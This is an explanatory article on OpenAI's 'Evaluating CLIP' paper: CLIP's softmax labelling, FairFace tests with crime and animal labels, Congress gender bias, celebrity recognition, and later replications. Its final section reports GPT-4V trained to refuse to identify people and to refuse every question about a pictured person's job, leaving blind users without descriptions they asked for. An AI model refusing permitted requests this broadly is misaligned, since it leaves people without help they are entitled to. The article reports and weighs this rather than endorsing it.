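# OpenAI's "Evaluating CLIP" Paper (August 2021): Its Tests, Its Argument and Its Place in OpenAI's Release Decisions

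## CLIP and the origin of the August 2021 paper

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a neural network that OpenAI released in January 2021. It scores how well different pieces of text match an image. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with text found alongside it, and presented it mainly as a tool for sorting images into categories that a user names in ordinary words.

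"Evaluating CLIP: Towards Characterization of Broader Capabilities and Downstream Implications" is a five-page paper that six researchers posted to the preprint server arXiv on 5 August 2021. They tested whether CLIP attaches demeaning or stereotyped labels to photographs of people, and how well it identifies faces. They argued from the results that high accuracy on benchmarks does not show that a general-purpose model is fit for use.

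The tests come from Section 7 of the technical paper that introduced CLIP ("the CLIP paper"), which had been on arXiv for about five months by August. OpenAI had announced some of the headline numbers even earlier. The August paper mostly adds the argument, which depends heavily on how CLIP arrives at a label.

### How CLIP arrives at a label

CLIP has an image encoder, which converts a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder, which converts text into a vector of the same length. OpenAI's blog post *CLIP* (2021) describes the training task as predicting which of 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets came with a given image. Training moves an image's vector towards the vector for its own text and away from the vectors for the other texts. CLIP measures closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way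 and 0 when they are at right angles.

Classification reuses this machinery with no further training, which is why the field calls it "zero-shot". The user types a list of labels, the label set, often in a template such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP computes the cosine similarity between the image and each label. According to OpenAI's README for the *CLIP* code, the model multiplies each similarity by 100, and a function called the softmax then converts the results into probabilities. For similarities s₁ to sₙ, the probability of label i is:

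pᵢ = exp(100·sᵢ) / [exp(100·s₁) + … + exp(100·sₙ)]

The CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), describes the multiplier as a scaling factor learned during training and capped at 100.

Take an invented example, a photograph of a ten-year-old. The user has supplied the labels "thief", "woman" and "man", and later adds "child".

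| Label | Cosine similarity | Probability with three labels | Probability after adding "child" |
|---|---|---|---|
| thief | 0.245 | 51% | 15% |
| woman | 0.240 | 31% | 9% |
| man | 0.235 | 19% | 6% |
| child | 0.260 | – | 69% |

(Rounding keeps the columns from adding up to exactly 100%.)

The similarities in the first three rows are nearly identical. Without the multiplier, the softmax would give each of those labels a probability of about a third. With it, a similarity gap of 0.005 makes one label about 1.65 times as probable as another, and a gap of 0.01 makes it about 2.7 times as probable. So a very slight association between a face and the word "thief" is enough to make "thief" the top label if no other label fits better.

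Adding "child" fixes the output but doesn't change how strongly CLIP associates the photograph with "thief". Their similarity is still 0.245, and "thief" is still 1.65 times as probable as "woman". The output changes because "child" takes most of the probability from the other three labels. A label that fits the picture badly, such as "helicopter" with a similarity of 0.150, would not have helped because it would take less than 0.01% of the probability.

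The softmax also has no built-in way to reject the whole list. The probabilities always sum to one, so a user who supplies only "thief" and "criminal" and takes the top label will get one of them for every photograph, even one of furniture. To allow for no match, the user has to add a catch-all label or ignore any label whose probability falls below some threshold.

OpenAI's own tests produced a result much like the invented case. When the label set combined race categories with a few terms such as "criminal" and "animal", CLIP put about 32.3% of the images of people aged 0–20 into the offensive categories. Adding the label "child" cut that to about 8.7%.

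### Why labels written by the user were a new problem

Most image classifiers before CLIP had a fixed list of categories. For example, a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of hand-labelled photographs, can output only 1,000 categories. OpenAI explained in the blog post that changing the categories meant building a new dataset, attaching a new output layer to the network and training it again. This is slow and expensive. ImageNet required more than 25,000 workers to annotate 14 million images. A CLIP user can change the categories by typing different words.

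Researchers had worked on classifying images into categories absent from the training data for more than a decade before CLIP. In 2016 a group at Facebook's AI laboratory used text from Flickr photographs to reach 11.5% accuracy on ImageNet with no ImageNet-style training for the task, an impressive demonstration but too inaccurate for a product. CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a well-known conventional network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples on which such networks train. This made it accurate enough that people might build products with it.

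Checking CLIP for harmful outputs is harder than checking a fixed classifier, whose developer knows every label it can produce. That developer can leave out a label such as "criminal", or include it and measure how often the model assigns it and to whom. OpenAI could do neither for CLIP in general, because users write the labels themselves. The August paper compares this difficulty to that of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, many of whose abilities were discovered only when people tested for them.

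CLIP's results also depend on which labels the user leaves out, as the "child" example shows, and on how the user words the rest. OpenAI conceded in the blog post that CLIP can be sensitive to phrasing and that good results sometimes take trial and error. The researchers call choosing and wording the labels "class design".

### From January to August 2021

OpenAI released CLIP on 5 January 2021, according to Matthew Brems's *A Beginner's Guide to the CLIP Model*. It published the blog post and code that month, along with a model card, a short document stating a model's intended uses and limits. The copy of the *Model Card* on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, is dated January 2021 and describes CLIP as a research model that OpenAI did not develop for general deployment.

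The January blog post already contained the "child" result and gave CLIP's accuracy at naming celebrities from photographs, which was 59.2% with 100 candidates and 43.3% with 1,000. OpenAI had therefore run at least these tests before it announced the model, seven months before the August paper appeared. The post referred readers to "our paper" for more on the challenges the model poses. The arXiv version of the CLIP paper is dated 26 February 2021.

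There is no sign that the August paper was published at a conference or in a journal. dblp, the main computer science bibliography, lists it only as a preprint. It could still have been presented at a workshop, since many workshops publish no proceedings, but there is no known record of this.

Five of the six authors had also written the CLIP paper:

- Sandhini Agarwal and Gretchen Krueger, the first two names, were policy researchers at OpenAI.
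- Jack Clark had been OpenAI's policy director. He had left by August and co-founded Anthropic, another AI company, and a footnote says that he did the work while at OpenAI.
- Alec Radford and Jong Wook Kim were the technical researchers who shared first authorship of the CLIP paper.
- Miles Brundage, another policy researcher at OpenAI, is the exception. The CLIP paper thanks him for feedback but does not list him as an author.

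Radford and Kim are listed first on the CLIP paper, which is mostly about building and measuring the model, while the policy researchers are listed first on the August paper. It seems reasonable to read the August paper as the policy team's case, made with Radford and Kim, who knew the model best. Nearly everyone on it had contributed to the work they were evaluating.

### What changed between the two texts

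"Evaluating CLIP" repeats three sets of results from Section 7 with the same numbers, so they add nothing new about CLIP's behaviour. The first comes from a test on FairFace, a set of face photographs balanced across seven race categories. The researchers added labels for crimes and animals to see which faces CLIP would assign them to. The second comes from tests on official photographs of members of the US Congress, which compared the labels CLIP attached to women and to men. The third is the table of results on celebrities.

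The August paper drops the FairFace accuracy tables and the perfect score on the Congress photographs, both of which appeared in Section 7 of the CLIP paper. The tables opened that section's study of bias and showed how often CLIP correctly named the race, gender and age category of a FairFace photograph. Its accuracy on gender was above 95% in every race category, and it told men from women in the Congress photographs without error. Radford and colleagues could therefore set good accuracy scores directly beside the offensive labels that the same model produced.

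Omitting those figures is a slightly odd choice, because they were about the best evidence available for the August paper's thesis that accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model is fit for use. They showed that CLIP identified gender almost perfectly, yet it still labeled some of the same faces as animals. The figures may have been left out for lack of space, since the paper is only five pages long. Somebody who reads only the August paper sees the harmful outputs without the reassuring scores that would normally have accompanied them.

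The August paper also shortens the surveillance material. It drops all the tests on footage from fixed security cameras that Section 7 had included, along with a judgement that had made the celebrity results seem less worrying. Radford and colleagues had reasoned that CLIP had little appeal for in-demand surveillance tasks such as face recognition, because large datasets and strong specialised systems already existed for them. The August paper keeps their more worrying point, that CLIP makes certain niche tasks easier because nobody has to collect training data for them.

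The last cut removed a list of future work suggested for outside researchers, which included building suites of tests for models like CLIP and looking for uses sensitive enough that policymakers might need to step in. The general appeal for "community exploration" remained.

In place of all this, "Evaluating CLIP" adds a recommendation and an argument about the word "better". Section 7 had already shown that class design matters, and the August paper concludes that somebody should teach users to do it carefully. This follows reasonably from the "child" result, although it places part of the burden of avoiding harm on people who may not know that leaving out one class name can lead CLIP to label a child a "thief". The paper also argues that researchers' habit of calling the model with the higher benchmark score the better model is inaccurate, and possibly dangerous once people start to deploy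 such models. It proposes that "better" should also take into account who will use a model, for what, and with what effects on other people.

### How the press read it

Coverage in August 2021 treated the paper as new evidence. VentureBeat's *Audit finds gender and age bias in OpenAI's CLIP model* attributed the findings to an OpenAI audit "conducted with Jack Clark", whom it identified as the company's former policy director. The article did not mention that Clark had done the work as an OpenAI employee, or that OpenAI had published results from it on the day it announced CLIP. Readers could easily have thought that OpenAI had brought in someone from outside to inspect a finished product.

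VentureBeat quoted the argument about "better" models at some length but left out the "child" result. Its article explains that badly defined categories can produce biased outputs, then gives figures for only one label set, so the percentages read as fixed properties of CLIP. They depend on both the model and the list of labels, and "Evaluating CLIP" showed how much they could change when the list changed.

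The trade site Biometric Update picked up the story from there in *Bias found in new OpenAI computer vision model*, which repeated the word "audit" and misreported one of the main numbers. CLIP had given a non-human label to 4.9% of 10,000 FairFace photographs, and to roughly 14% of the photographs of Black people. The site reported instead that Black people made up roughly 14% of the mislabelled photographs. If the seven race categories were about equal in size, as FairFace's design intends, around 200 of the mislabelled photographs showed Black people, or some 40% of the total. The site's figure was close to Black people's share of the whole dataset, so it hid how heavily the worst errors were concentrated on them.

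## The FairFace test: people labelled as criminals or animals

The percentages that the press muddled came from a test in *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021). CLIP had to pick one of 21 labels for each of 10,000 face photographs from FairFace. Fourteen labels covered FairFace's seven race categories, once for men and once for women. The other seven were "thief", "criminal", "suspicious person", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan". The test used ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP whose image encoder is a Vision Transformer, a network that processes a picture as a grid of small patches.

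None of the last seven labels could be correct, since a face doesn't show whether somebody has committed a crime. The researchers wanted to know whether "denigration harms", meaning offensive or disparaging outputs about people, fell more heavily on some groups than on others. The animal labels had an ugly precedent in 2015, when Google's photo app labelled pictures of a Black man and his friend as gorillas. *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) described the problem as still unsolved eight years later.

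### Which faces got which labels

CLIP chose an animal label for 4.9% of the photographs (confidence interval 4.6% to 5.4%). For Black faces the rate was 14.4% (interval 12.6% to 16.4%), nearly twice the next-highest group's rate. CLIP chose crime labels more often than animal labels, and the groups ranked in a different order.

| FairFace category | Crime label (%) | Animal label (%) | Either (%) |
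|---|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9 | 5.5 | 30.4 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 7.6 | 32.0 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 2.0 | 21.7 |
| Black | 16.4 | 14.4 | 30.8 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 3.7 | 14.5 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

The last column adds up the other two. By that measure, CLIP gave White, Black and Indian people offensive labels about equally often, but the kind of label differed. Each photograph gets only one top label, so a Black face that CLIP labelled "gorilla" could not also count towards "criminal". CLIP might well have given Black faces crime-related labels more often if the list had not included animals.

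CLIP gave crime labels to White faces at the highest rate, which is surprising given familiar stereotypes. A crime label such as "suspicious person" had to score higher than the race-and-gender label that described the face, and this may have been easier for White faces. Captions seldom mention that somebody is white, so CLIP may have learned only a weak link between White faces and a phrase like "White man". This is conjecture, but some later tests without race labels are consistent with it.

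CLIP gave crime labels to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women. Among people aged 0–20, about 18% received a crime label and 14% an animal label, while about 12% of people aged 20–60 received a crime label. The text says that about 0% of people over 70 received a crime label, but a table gives 10.4% for crime and animal labels combined. If both figures are right, about one in ten people over 70 received an animal label, which the paper doesn't discuss.

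### What adding "child" changed

The list had labels for men and women but none for children, so no label fitted a photograph of a six-year-old well. Agarwal and colleagues ran the test again with "child" added. The share of 3–9-year-olds given a crime or animal label fell from 35.0% to 4.3%, and the share of 10–19-year-olds fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. The rates for adults changed little, going from 13.9% to 13.4% for people in their thirties and from 19.1% to 18.6% for people in their fifties. This is roughly what one would expect, since "child" describes young children well, older teenagers less well and adults not at all.

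As with the invented photograph of the ten-year-old, the extra label hides CLIP's association between a face and "thief" without removing it. The association can resurface wherever an application uses CLIP without a list of competing labels. Image search is the obvious case: a user types one phrase, and the software ranks pictures by their similarity to it. Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, measured bias in this setting with a smaller CLIP model. They ranked FairFace photographs against phrases that described a person as, for example, "criminal", "smart" or "honest", and looked at the top 1,000 for each phrase. Their score was

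ln(share of the most over-represented group ÷ the share it should have had)

so that 0 means perfect balance. CLIP averaged 0.233 for gender and 0.549 for race. Since e^0.549 is about 1.73, the most over-represented race typically took about 1.7 times its fair share of the top places. No extra label could have changed that, because there was no list to add it to.

The August paper doesn't report results by race for the list that included "child", so it doesn't show whether adding that label narrowed the racial gap in animal labels. CLIP had given animal labels most often to Black people and to people under 20, but the published figures don't show how many of the photographs with animal labels showed people in both groups. The new label would have removed much of the gap if most of the Black people given animal labels were children, but not if most were adults.

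### Repeating the test on other models

Berg and colleagues, who worked together through a student AI society at Oxford, also tried to repeat the FairFace test. They complained that the original description lacked detail. In particular, they couldn't tell whether OpenAI had put the labels into a template, as in "a photo of a criminal", or used the bare words. They chose the template "a photo of a {}", which was standard for CLIP, and ran the test on the smaller model ViT-B/16, although they had used ViT-L/14 elsewhere in the paper.

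Berg and colleagues found almost no animal labels, with no group above 0.2%. The share of faces given crime-related labels was 3.0% for Black faces, down from 16.4% in OpenAI's test, and 2.7% for Indian faces, down from 24.4%. For White faces it was 26.9%, slightly higher than OpenAI's figure. Because Berg and colleagues changed the model and perhaps also the wording, their result doesn't show which change caused the difference.

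Their other experiments do show that wording matters by itself. When they dropped the template, accuracy fell significantly for all images. Without changing CLIP's weights, they also trained two artificial "words" to go in front of every label and make a person's gender hard for another network to predict from CLIP's similarity scores. With this prefix, the share of White faces given crime-related labels fell from 26.9% to 14.9%, while the share of Black and White faces given animal labels rose from 0.2% to 0.8%.

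Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) repeated the test in *DATACOMP*, which compared ways of building training sets for CLIP-style models. They tested their two best large models, both with the ViT-L/14 design. They trained one on 1.4 billion image-text pairs that they had filtered from the web after blurring the faces they detected. They trained the other on a different selection of web pairs plus four outside collections, whose faces had not been blurred. They also ran the crime labels and the animal labels separately, so the two kinds no longer competed.

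On FairFace, neither model gave an animal label to more than 0.1% of any group. Crime labels were more common, and the table shows their rates alongside the earlier results.

| Crime label (%) | OpenAI ViT-L/14 (Agarwal and colleagues) | OpenAI ViT-B/16 (Berg and colleagues) | Filtered web data (Gadre and colleagues) | Web data plus outside collections (Gadre and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
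| White | 24.9 | 26.9 | 24.3 | 16.8 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 2.7 | 8.8 | 21.5 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 8.8 | 23.7 | 20.9 |
| Black | 16.4 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 18.4 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 4.8 | 14.3 | 22.9 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 35.3 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.5 | 8.6 | 30.9 |

The last two columns make the most useful comparison, because those models shared a design, a training procedure and a set of labels but had different training data. That difference was enough to move White faces from the highest rate of crime labels to the lowest, and Southeast Asian faces from the second lowest to the highest. The racial ranking from any one of these tests therefore shouldn't be treated as a fact about CLIP-style models in general. In all four tests, however, at least one group got a crime label in about a quarter or more of its photographs.

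The most notorious figure, the 14.4% animal rate for Black faces, has less support from these repetitions. Three other models produced far lower rates, but none of the repetitions ran OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on FairFace with the original list, so they don't refute the figure. The result may be specific to that model, or to wording that OpenAI didn't report.

### "Human being" and larger training sets

In their 2023 study, Birhane and colleagues changed both the photographs and the labels. They used the Chicago Face Database, which contains portraits of 597 people in identical grey T-shirts against a white background. Unlike the people in FairFace, they had agreed to take part, been paid and stated their own race and gender. The researchers kept the seven offensive labels but replaced all 14 race-and-gender labels with one harmless label, "human being".

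OpenAI's ViT-L/14 labelled only 13.4% of the faces "human being", compared with the 12.5% expected from picking at random among the eight labels. "Suspicious person" was prominent among the other labels it assigned.

The 13.4% has the same weakness as the original figures for children, because the list lacked the label that would have fitted best. "Human being" is a strange caption for a portrait. Most people would write "man" or "woman", and CLIP learned from what people write. Birhane and colleagues concede that replacing "human being" with a synonym, or changing the template or the model, could flip their results. The result still shows how badly CLIP can perform with a list that a careless developer might write.

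The study mainly aimed to find out what happens as training sets grow. OpenAI has never released its training data, so the researchers used OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains CLIP-style models on public data. They compared two ViT-L/14 models, one trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image-text pairs, and the other on LAION-2B, which has more than 2 billion. From the smaller dataset to the larger, the share of Black men labelled "criminal" rose from 14.0% to 77.4% and the share of Black women from 21.2% to 41.3%, while accuracy on ImageNet improved by 1.5 percentage points. The figures for OpenAI's own model were 20.4% for Black men and 22.1% for Black women.

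A follow-up complicated the story. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, examined 14 models, although several were snapshots of the same training run and only three designs came in versions for both datasets. For Black men, the "criminal" rate moved as follows:

| Design | LAION-400M (%) | LAION-2B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 (428 million parameters) | 12.4 | 77.4 |
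| ViT-B/16 (150 million) | 89.0 | 49.5 |
| ViT-B/32 (151 million) | 99.5 | 79.6 |

So more data was associated with a large rise in the big model and a fall in both small ones. (The 12.4% differs from the earlier 14.0%, apparently because the follow-up averaged two snapshots.) The follow-up tested only one large design, which is weak evidence for a rule about large models. The researchers also acknowledge that they couldn't control the batch size or the number of training epochs (passes through the data), and that these probably influenced the results.

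In the big model, nearly all of the change for Black men was a swap between two crime labels. "Criminal" gained 63 percentage points while "suspicious person" lost 65, and "human being" gained about one. This would hardly have shown up in the original test, which counted "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person" together. White women fared much worse by that count, with "human being" losing 56 points and the two crime labels gaining 55 between them. In ViT-B/16, "human being" gained 31 points for Black men, which is a real improvement.

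The animal labels scored close to zero in every model. "Evaluating CLIP" nonetheless says that the models assigned animal labels instead of "human being", which contradicts its own scores.

With no race labels on the list, the "criminal" rate was higher for Black men than for White men in all three designs and on both datasets. This is consistent with the idea that White faces topped the original ranking partly because CLIP matched them only weakly to the label "White man". But these tests used different photographs and models, so that explanation remains unproven.

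### Looking for the cause in the training data

If the training data can reorder the results this much, it is worth examining. Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect CLIP's training data, so researchers have studied the LAION collections instead. These are not wholly independent of CLIP, since LAION used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to decide which image-text pairs to keep.

Part of the imbalance is in how often each group appears. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) sampled about a million image addresses from the two main parts of LAION's largest collection and analysed the 79,902 faces they could recover. According to both automatic classifiers they used, White people made up 50–60% of the faces, men outnumbered women and people aged 20–39 were heavily over-represented. Men were also over-represented among faces with angry expressions. The study covered only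 the data, so it doesn't show that these imbalances cause a model to label people as criminals.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, examined the association more directly. They used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender and race of almost 200 million people in the collection, then compared the people in images whose captions contained at least one of 63 crime-related words with the people in the collection as a whole. In the images with crime-related captions, the share of men was 57% higher, that of Black people 51% higher and that of Middle Eastern people 206% higher, while the shares of White and East Asian people were each 22% lower.

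Girrbach and colleagues present this as confirmation of OpenAI's findings. The result for men does match, but the result for White people doesn't, because OpenAI's model gave them crime labels more often than it did people of any other group. If OpenAI's training data resembled LAION's, captions that link a group with crime can't fully explain who received a crime label on FairFace. The rest of the label list probably also had a considerable effect.

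The researchers then tested whether bias in the data predicts bias in the models. For each of more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "client", they measured how often the word accompanied pictures of women rather than men. They compared this with how strongly CLIP-style models trained on LAION-400M associated the word with each gender. In a straight-line fit, bias in the data explained roughly 60–70% of the variation in the models' gender bias. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared alongside people who weren't white.

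## The tests on members of Congress and celebrities, and the question of surveillance

OpenAI also tested CLIP for gender bias, using official photographs of members of the US Congress. Unlike the FairFace test, which had added deliberately offensive labels, this test mostly used ordinary words such as "executive" and "brown hair". These might well be true of the person pictured, so the researchers looked for bias in how often CLIP attached each word to women and to men.

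"Evaluating CLIP" took the design of its test on members of Congress from *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems* (Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues, 2020), a study of commercial services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. A customer sends one of these services a picture and gets back a few labels. Congressional portraits suit a test of gender bias because everyone in them has the same job, wears business clothes and looks at the camera. If a service labels the men "businessperson" and the women "television presenter", a difference in their jobs can't be the reason.

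Google's service gave portraits of women about three times as many labels for physical traits as it gave portraits of men (5.3 against 1.8). It gave portraits of men about 1.5 times as many occupation labels as portraits of women (4.7 against 3.0). It labelled more than half of the women "hairstyle" and hardly any of the men, although by the researchers' count women were only 1.1 times as likely to have visible hair. Amazon's service labelled some of the women "kid" or "teen", although the youngest member of Congress was 34.

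Most of Google's labels were accurate, and human checkers usually agreed with them. But any picture has many true labels, and a service that reports only a few can be biased in which ones it chooses, even if all of them are accurate. Schwemmer and colleagues therefore compared people whose pictures had the same content. If men and women wear suits equally often, an unbiased service should return "suit" equally often for both. An accuracy score can't detect this bias, so the study was a natural model for OpenAI's researchers.

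### Two label sets and two thresholds

The commercial services use their own vocabularies of labels, but CLIP has to be given a list, so Agarwal and colleagues gave it two. One contained 300 occupations, and the other combined the labels that the three services had returned for the portraits. The researchers counted every label whose probability passed a threshold, not just the top label, and set the threshold at 0.5% and then at 4%.

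The 300 labels share 100%, so an even split would give each label 0.33%. The 0.5% threshold is only 1.5 times that share, and the 4% threshold is 12 times. If the other 299 labels all matched a portrait equally well, a label would reach 0.5% with a cosine similarity just 0.004 above theirs, and 4% with one about 0.025 above.

The comparison with an even spread can mislead, though, when a few labels fit very well. If three of the 300 labels had 90% of the probability, the other 297 would average about 0.03% each, and a label at 0.5% would be roughly 15 times that average. The researchers didn't publish the full probabilities, so it's hard to say how much a 0.5% label means for these portraits.

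CLIP did well with the occupations at the 4% threshold, where the most probable labels for both men and women included "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. The researchers acknowledged that the lower threshold generally produced worse labels, but they didn't report how many portraits received these stereotyped labels.

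When given the services' combined labels, CLIP attached "brown hair" and "blonde" significantly more often to women, and "executive" and "doctor" disproportionately to men. It attached only four occupations more often to women. Three of them ("newscaster", "television presenter" and "newsreader") closely match Google's results, where "television presenter" was the only occupation attached more often to women. The fourth, "judge", is hard to describe as a low-status stereotype, and "Evaluating CLIP" does not explain this result.

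Lowering the threshold had a different effect on this list. At 4%, CLIP labelled some of the male politicians "executive" or "military person", but none of the women. At 0.5% it used both labels for both sexes, and the labels that distinguished men were more often about clothing, such as "suit" and "tie". The words it used for women's appearance were still uncommon for men. The August paper concludes that CLIP's gender biases appear especially among low-probability labels. That fits "nanny" and "mobster", but the difference in "executive" would appear in an application that used the 4% threshold.

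Part of the difference between the labels given to men and women may be accurate. No congresswoman in the 2020 study's portraits wore a necktie, so a model that attaches "tie" only to men is describing the portraits correctly. More of the women may also have been blonde. Schwemmer and colleagues checked some of this by counting the portraits in which hair was visible, but Agarwal and colleagues report no similar check, so their figures don't separate bias from real differences in appearance. The gap for "executive" and "doctor" is harder to explain by appearance, since a portrait in business clothes doesn't show that someone is either.

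### When a low-probability label matters

A program that displays only the top label would not have shown "nanny" or "mobster" for anyone. The researchers conceded that CLIP wasn't designed to return several labels at once, which is how they were using it. But they thought the weaker associations raised the question of what counts as safe enough behaviour, and they left that question open.

The answer depends a lot on the product. A photo-tagging tool that shows every label above a low threshold would show the stereotyped ones too. An image search for "housekeeper" may have no threshold, so even a weak match comes first if nothing matches better. The congresswomen would probably come far down the list if the collection included photographs of housekeepers at work, but they could fill the first page if it consisted of portraits of politicians.

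The Congress test compared labels for one picture, whereas a search compares pictures for one phrase. The two can give different results, so the test didn't measure this directly. The ranking tests that Berg and colleagues ran on FairFace are better evidence. Their average score for gender means the over-represented gender typically took about 1.26 times its fair share of the top places, a real but fairly modest effect.

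### Putting names to celebrities

OpenAI also tested whether CLIP could name celebrities in photographs. The researchers used about 8,000 images from the CelebA dataset and gave CLIP lists of 100, 1,000 or 2,000 names to choose from. They tried four versions of the model. In the table, "RN" marks those with a ResNet image encoder, and the last number in their names is roughly how many times as much computation they use as a standard ResNet-50.

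| Model | 100 names (%) | 1,000 names (%) | 2,000 names (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 59.2 | 43.3 | 42.2 |
| RN50x64 | 56.4 | 39.5 | 38.4 |
| RN50x16 | 52.7 | 37.4 | 36.3 |
| RN50x4 | 52.8 | 38.1 | 37.3 |
| Random guessing | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The best model was right about 59 times as often as random guessing with 100 names and more than 800 times as often with 2,000. Going from 1,000 names to 2,000 lowered its accuracy by only about one percentage point. Perhaps CLIP could identify some of the faces reliably and the others hardly at all, so extra names made little difference to either group.

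OpenAI acknowledged that CLIP performed well below the standard of commercial celebrity recognition. The researchers were struck that it had learned the names from its ordinary training data.

With 1,000 names to choose from, even the best model gave the wrong name for 56.7% of the images. As with any list of labels, the top label will be a name even when the person pictured isn't on the list. These problems make CLIP a poor tool for identifying a suspect, although a careless user might not notice them.

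Agarwal and colleagues added that lighter-skinned faces are over-represented in CelebA, and that they couldn't control for race, gender or age. The results therefore don't show whether CLIP recognised some groups better than others.

Celebrities have unusually many pictures online, but the researchers expected more powerful models to need fewer and fewer training images to link a face to a name. If so, models would eventually be able to identify people who aren't famous. The researchers cited the table as support, but it is rather thin evidence. It doesn't compare people who have many pictures online with people who have few, and RN50x16 did slightly worse than the smaller RN50x4 on all three lists.

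### The camera tests that the August paper left out

Section 7 of the CLIP paper had presented the celebrity results as part of a study of surveillance, alongside tests on footage from fixed security cameras. The researchers took 515 images from 12 video sequences and wrote their own captions. For each image, CLIP had to choose from at least six captions the one that described the main subject, such as an empty parking lot or a school campus. It chose correctly for 91.8% of the images.

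"Evaluating CLIP" then describes a harder version of the test, which added a caption that was nearly right, such as one mentioning a red car when the car in the picture was white. Accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the nearly right caption for 40.7% of the images. It made other mistakes on the remaining 8.2%, which is exactly the error rate of the easier test. CLIP apparently still recognised the general scene as often as before, but when it did, it got the detail right only about 56% of the time. In another test, the two captions differed only in a small detail, such as whether a person was standing in the corner, and CLIP's results were close to random.

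These results fit the CLIP paper's judgement that the model had little appeal for common surveillance tasks. OpenAI also hadn't designed it to locate objects in a picture or trace their outlines, which freely available software already did. (The model card ruled out surveillance uses however well CLIP performed.)

The 91.8% result gives some support to the warning about niche uses, which the August paper kept, because the researchers had sorted camera footage by scene using only a few typed captions. But many worrying uses depend on details, such as who is in the picture and what they are carrying, and CLIP was bad at details. The judgement that the August paper dropped seems about right for the CLIP of 2021. The warning and the prediction about faces and names applied more to later models.

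### How few pictures a model needs

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, tested something close to that prediction, namely whether somebody could use a CLIP-style model to discover that a particular person was in its training data. They put the person's name in a list of 1,000 and had the model choose a name for each of up to 30 photographs of the person. They repeated this with 21 phrasings, such as "a photo of" followed by the name. If the model chose the person's name more often than any other with at least one phrasing, they concluded that the training data had included captioned pictures of the person.

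The researchers used models trained on the public LAION-400M collection because they could search its captions for names. To keep the test hard, they chose people who appeared fewer than 300 times. With the ViT-L/14 model, the test correctly detected that about three in five of the people with only 25 to 50 images in the collection were in the training data. It produced no false alarms, but only eight of the 152 people were absent from the data, so this is weak evidence that false alarms are rare.

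In a second, more controlled experiment, the researchers trained small models on 2.8 million pairs, to which they had added a chosen number of captioned pictures of each of 100 people and none of another 100. With one picture per person, one model detected 24.9% of the people added. Ten pictures each were enough to detect about two-thirds. With 75 each, the models detected more than 95%, and the false-alarm rate stayed below 1.8%.

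The support for OpenAI's prediction is mixed. Among the models trained on LAION-400M, larger ones exposed more people, as the prediction would suggest. Among those trained on the small collection, size made no noticeable difference. Contrary to the prediction, these weak models learned most faces from ten pictures, while the much stronger LAION model needed 25 to 50 for a similar success rate. That isn't a fair comparison, because ten pictures are a far larger share of 2.8 million than 50 are of 400 million. Still, it suggests that the number of pictures needed depends on the rest of the training data as well as on the model's power.

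The method also differs from naming a stranger because its user must already know the person's name, and gets many photographs and 21 attempts. Everyone in the experiments was a celebrity of some kind, because Hintersdorf and colleagues didn't want to violate the privacy of private individuals. But plenty of people who aren't famous probably have 25 captioned pictures online, and the prediction was about people like them.

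The same concern now applies to image generators, some of which use CLIP to interpret a user's text. *NAMESAKES* (2026) presents a test of whether a generator has learned a consistent face for a person's name. The test doesn't require photographs of that person.

### Models that decline to name people

OpenAI used both sets of photographs again when it prepared a version of GPT-4 that could accept images. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a report on the model's safety, the company tested person identification on CelebA, on a second celebrity dataset and on the Congress portraits from the 2020 study. It used pictures of its own employees to represent private and semi-private people. The card cites "Evaluating CLIP" among studies of bias in "narrow computer vision systems", which is an odd description because the paper is about how general CLIP was.

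By then OpenAI was mainly asking whether GPT-4V would refuse to identify people. It trained the model to refuse such requests, and reported that the model did so more than 98% of the time and that training could bring its accuracy at identifying people down to 0%. Because these figures describe the model after that training, they don't show how many faces it could have named otherwise, or how many pictures it would have needed to learn them, so they can't settle the 2021 prediction. CLIP was not trained to refuse, so anyone who runs it with a list of names gets an answer.

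OpenAI took a similar approach to the problem that the Congress test had exposed. It trained GPT-4V to refuse what it called ungrounded inferences, which are conclusions that neither the picture nor the user's text supports. One of its examples was the question "what job does she have?" In internal tests the model refused all such requests. Refusing prevents the model from labeling a woman legislator a nanny, but also from identifying her job correctly.

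When a model refuses, people who would benefit from an answer go without one. Blind and partially sighted testers of Be My AI, an app built on GPT-4V, repeatedly asked for descriptions of the people they met and the faces in their own photographs. OpenAI said it was working on ways to describe faces without naming anyone. It left open whether a model should identify public figures such as Alan Turing, and whether visually impaired users should get special consideration.

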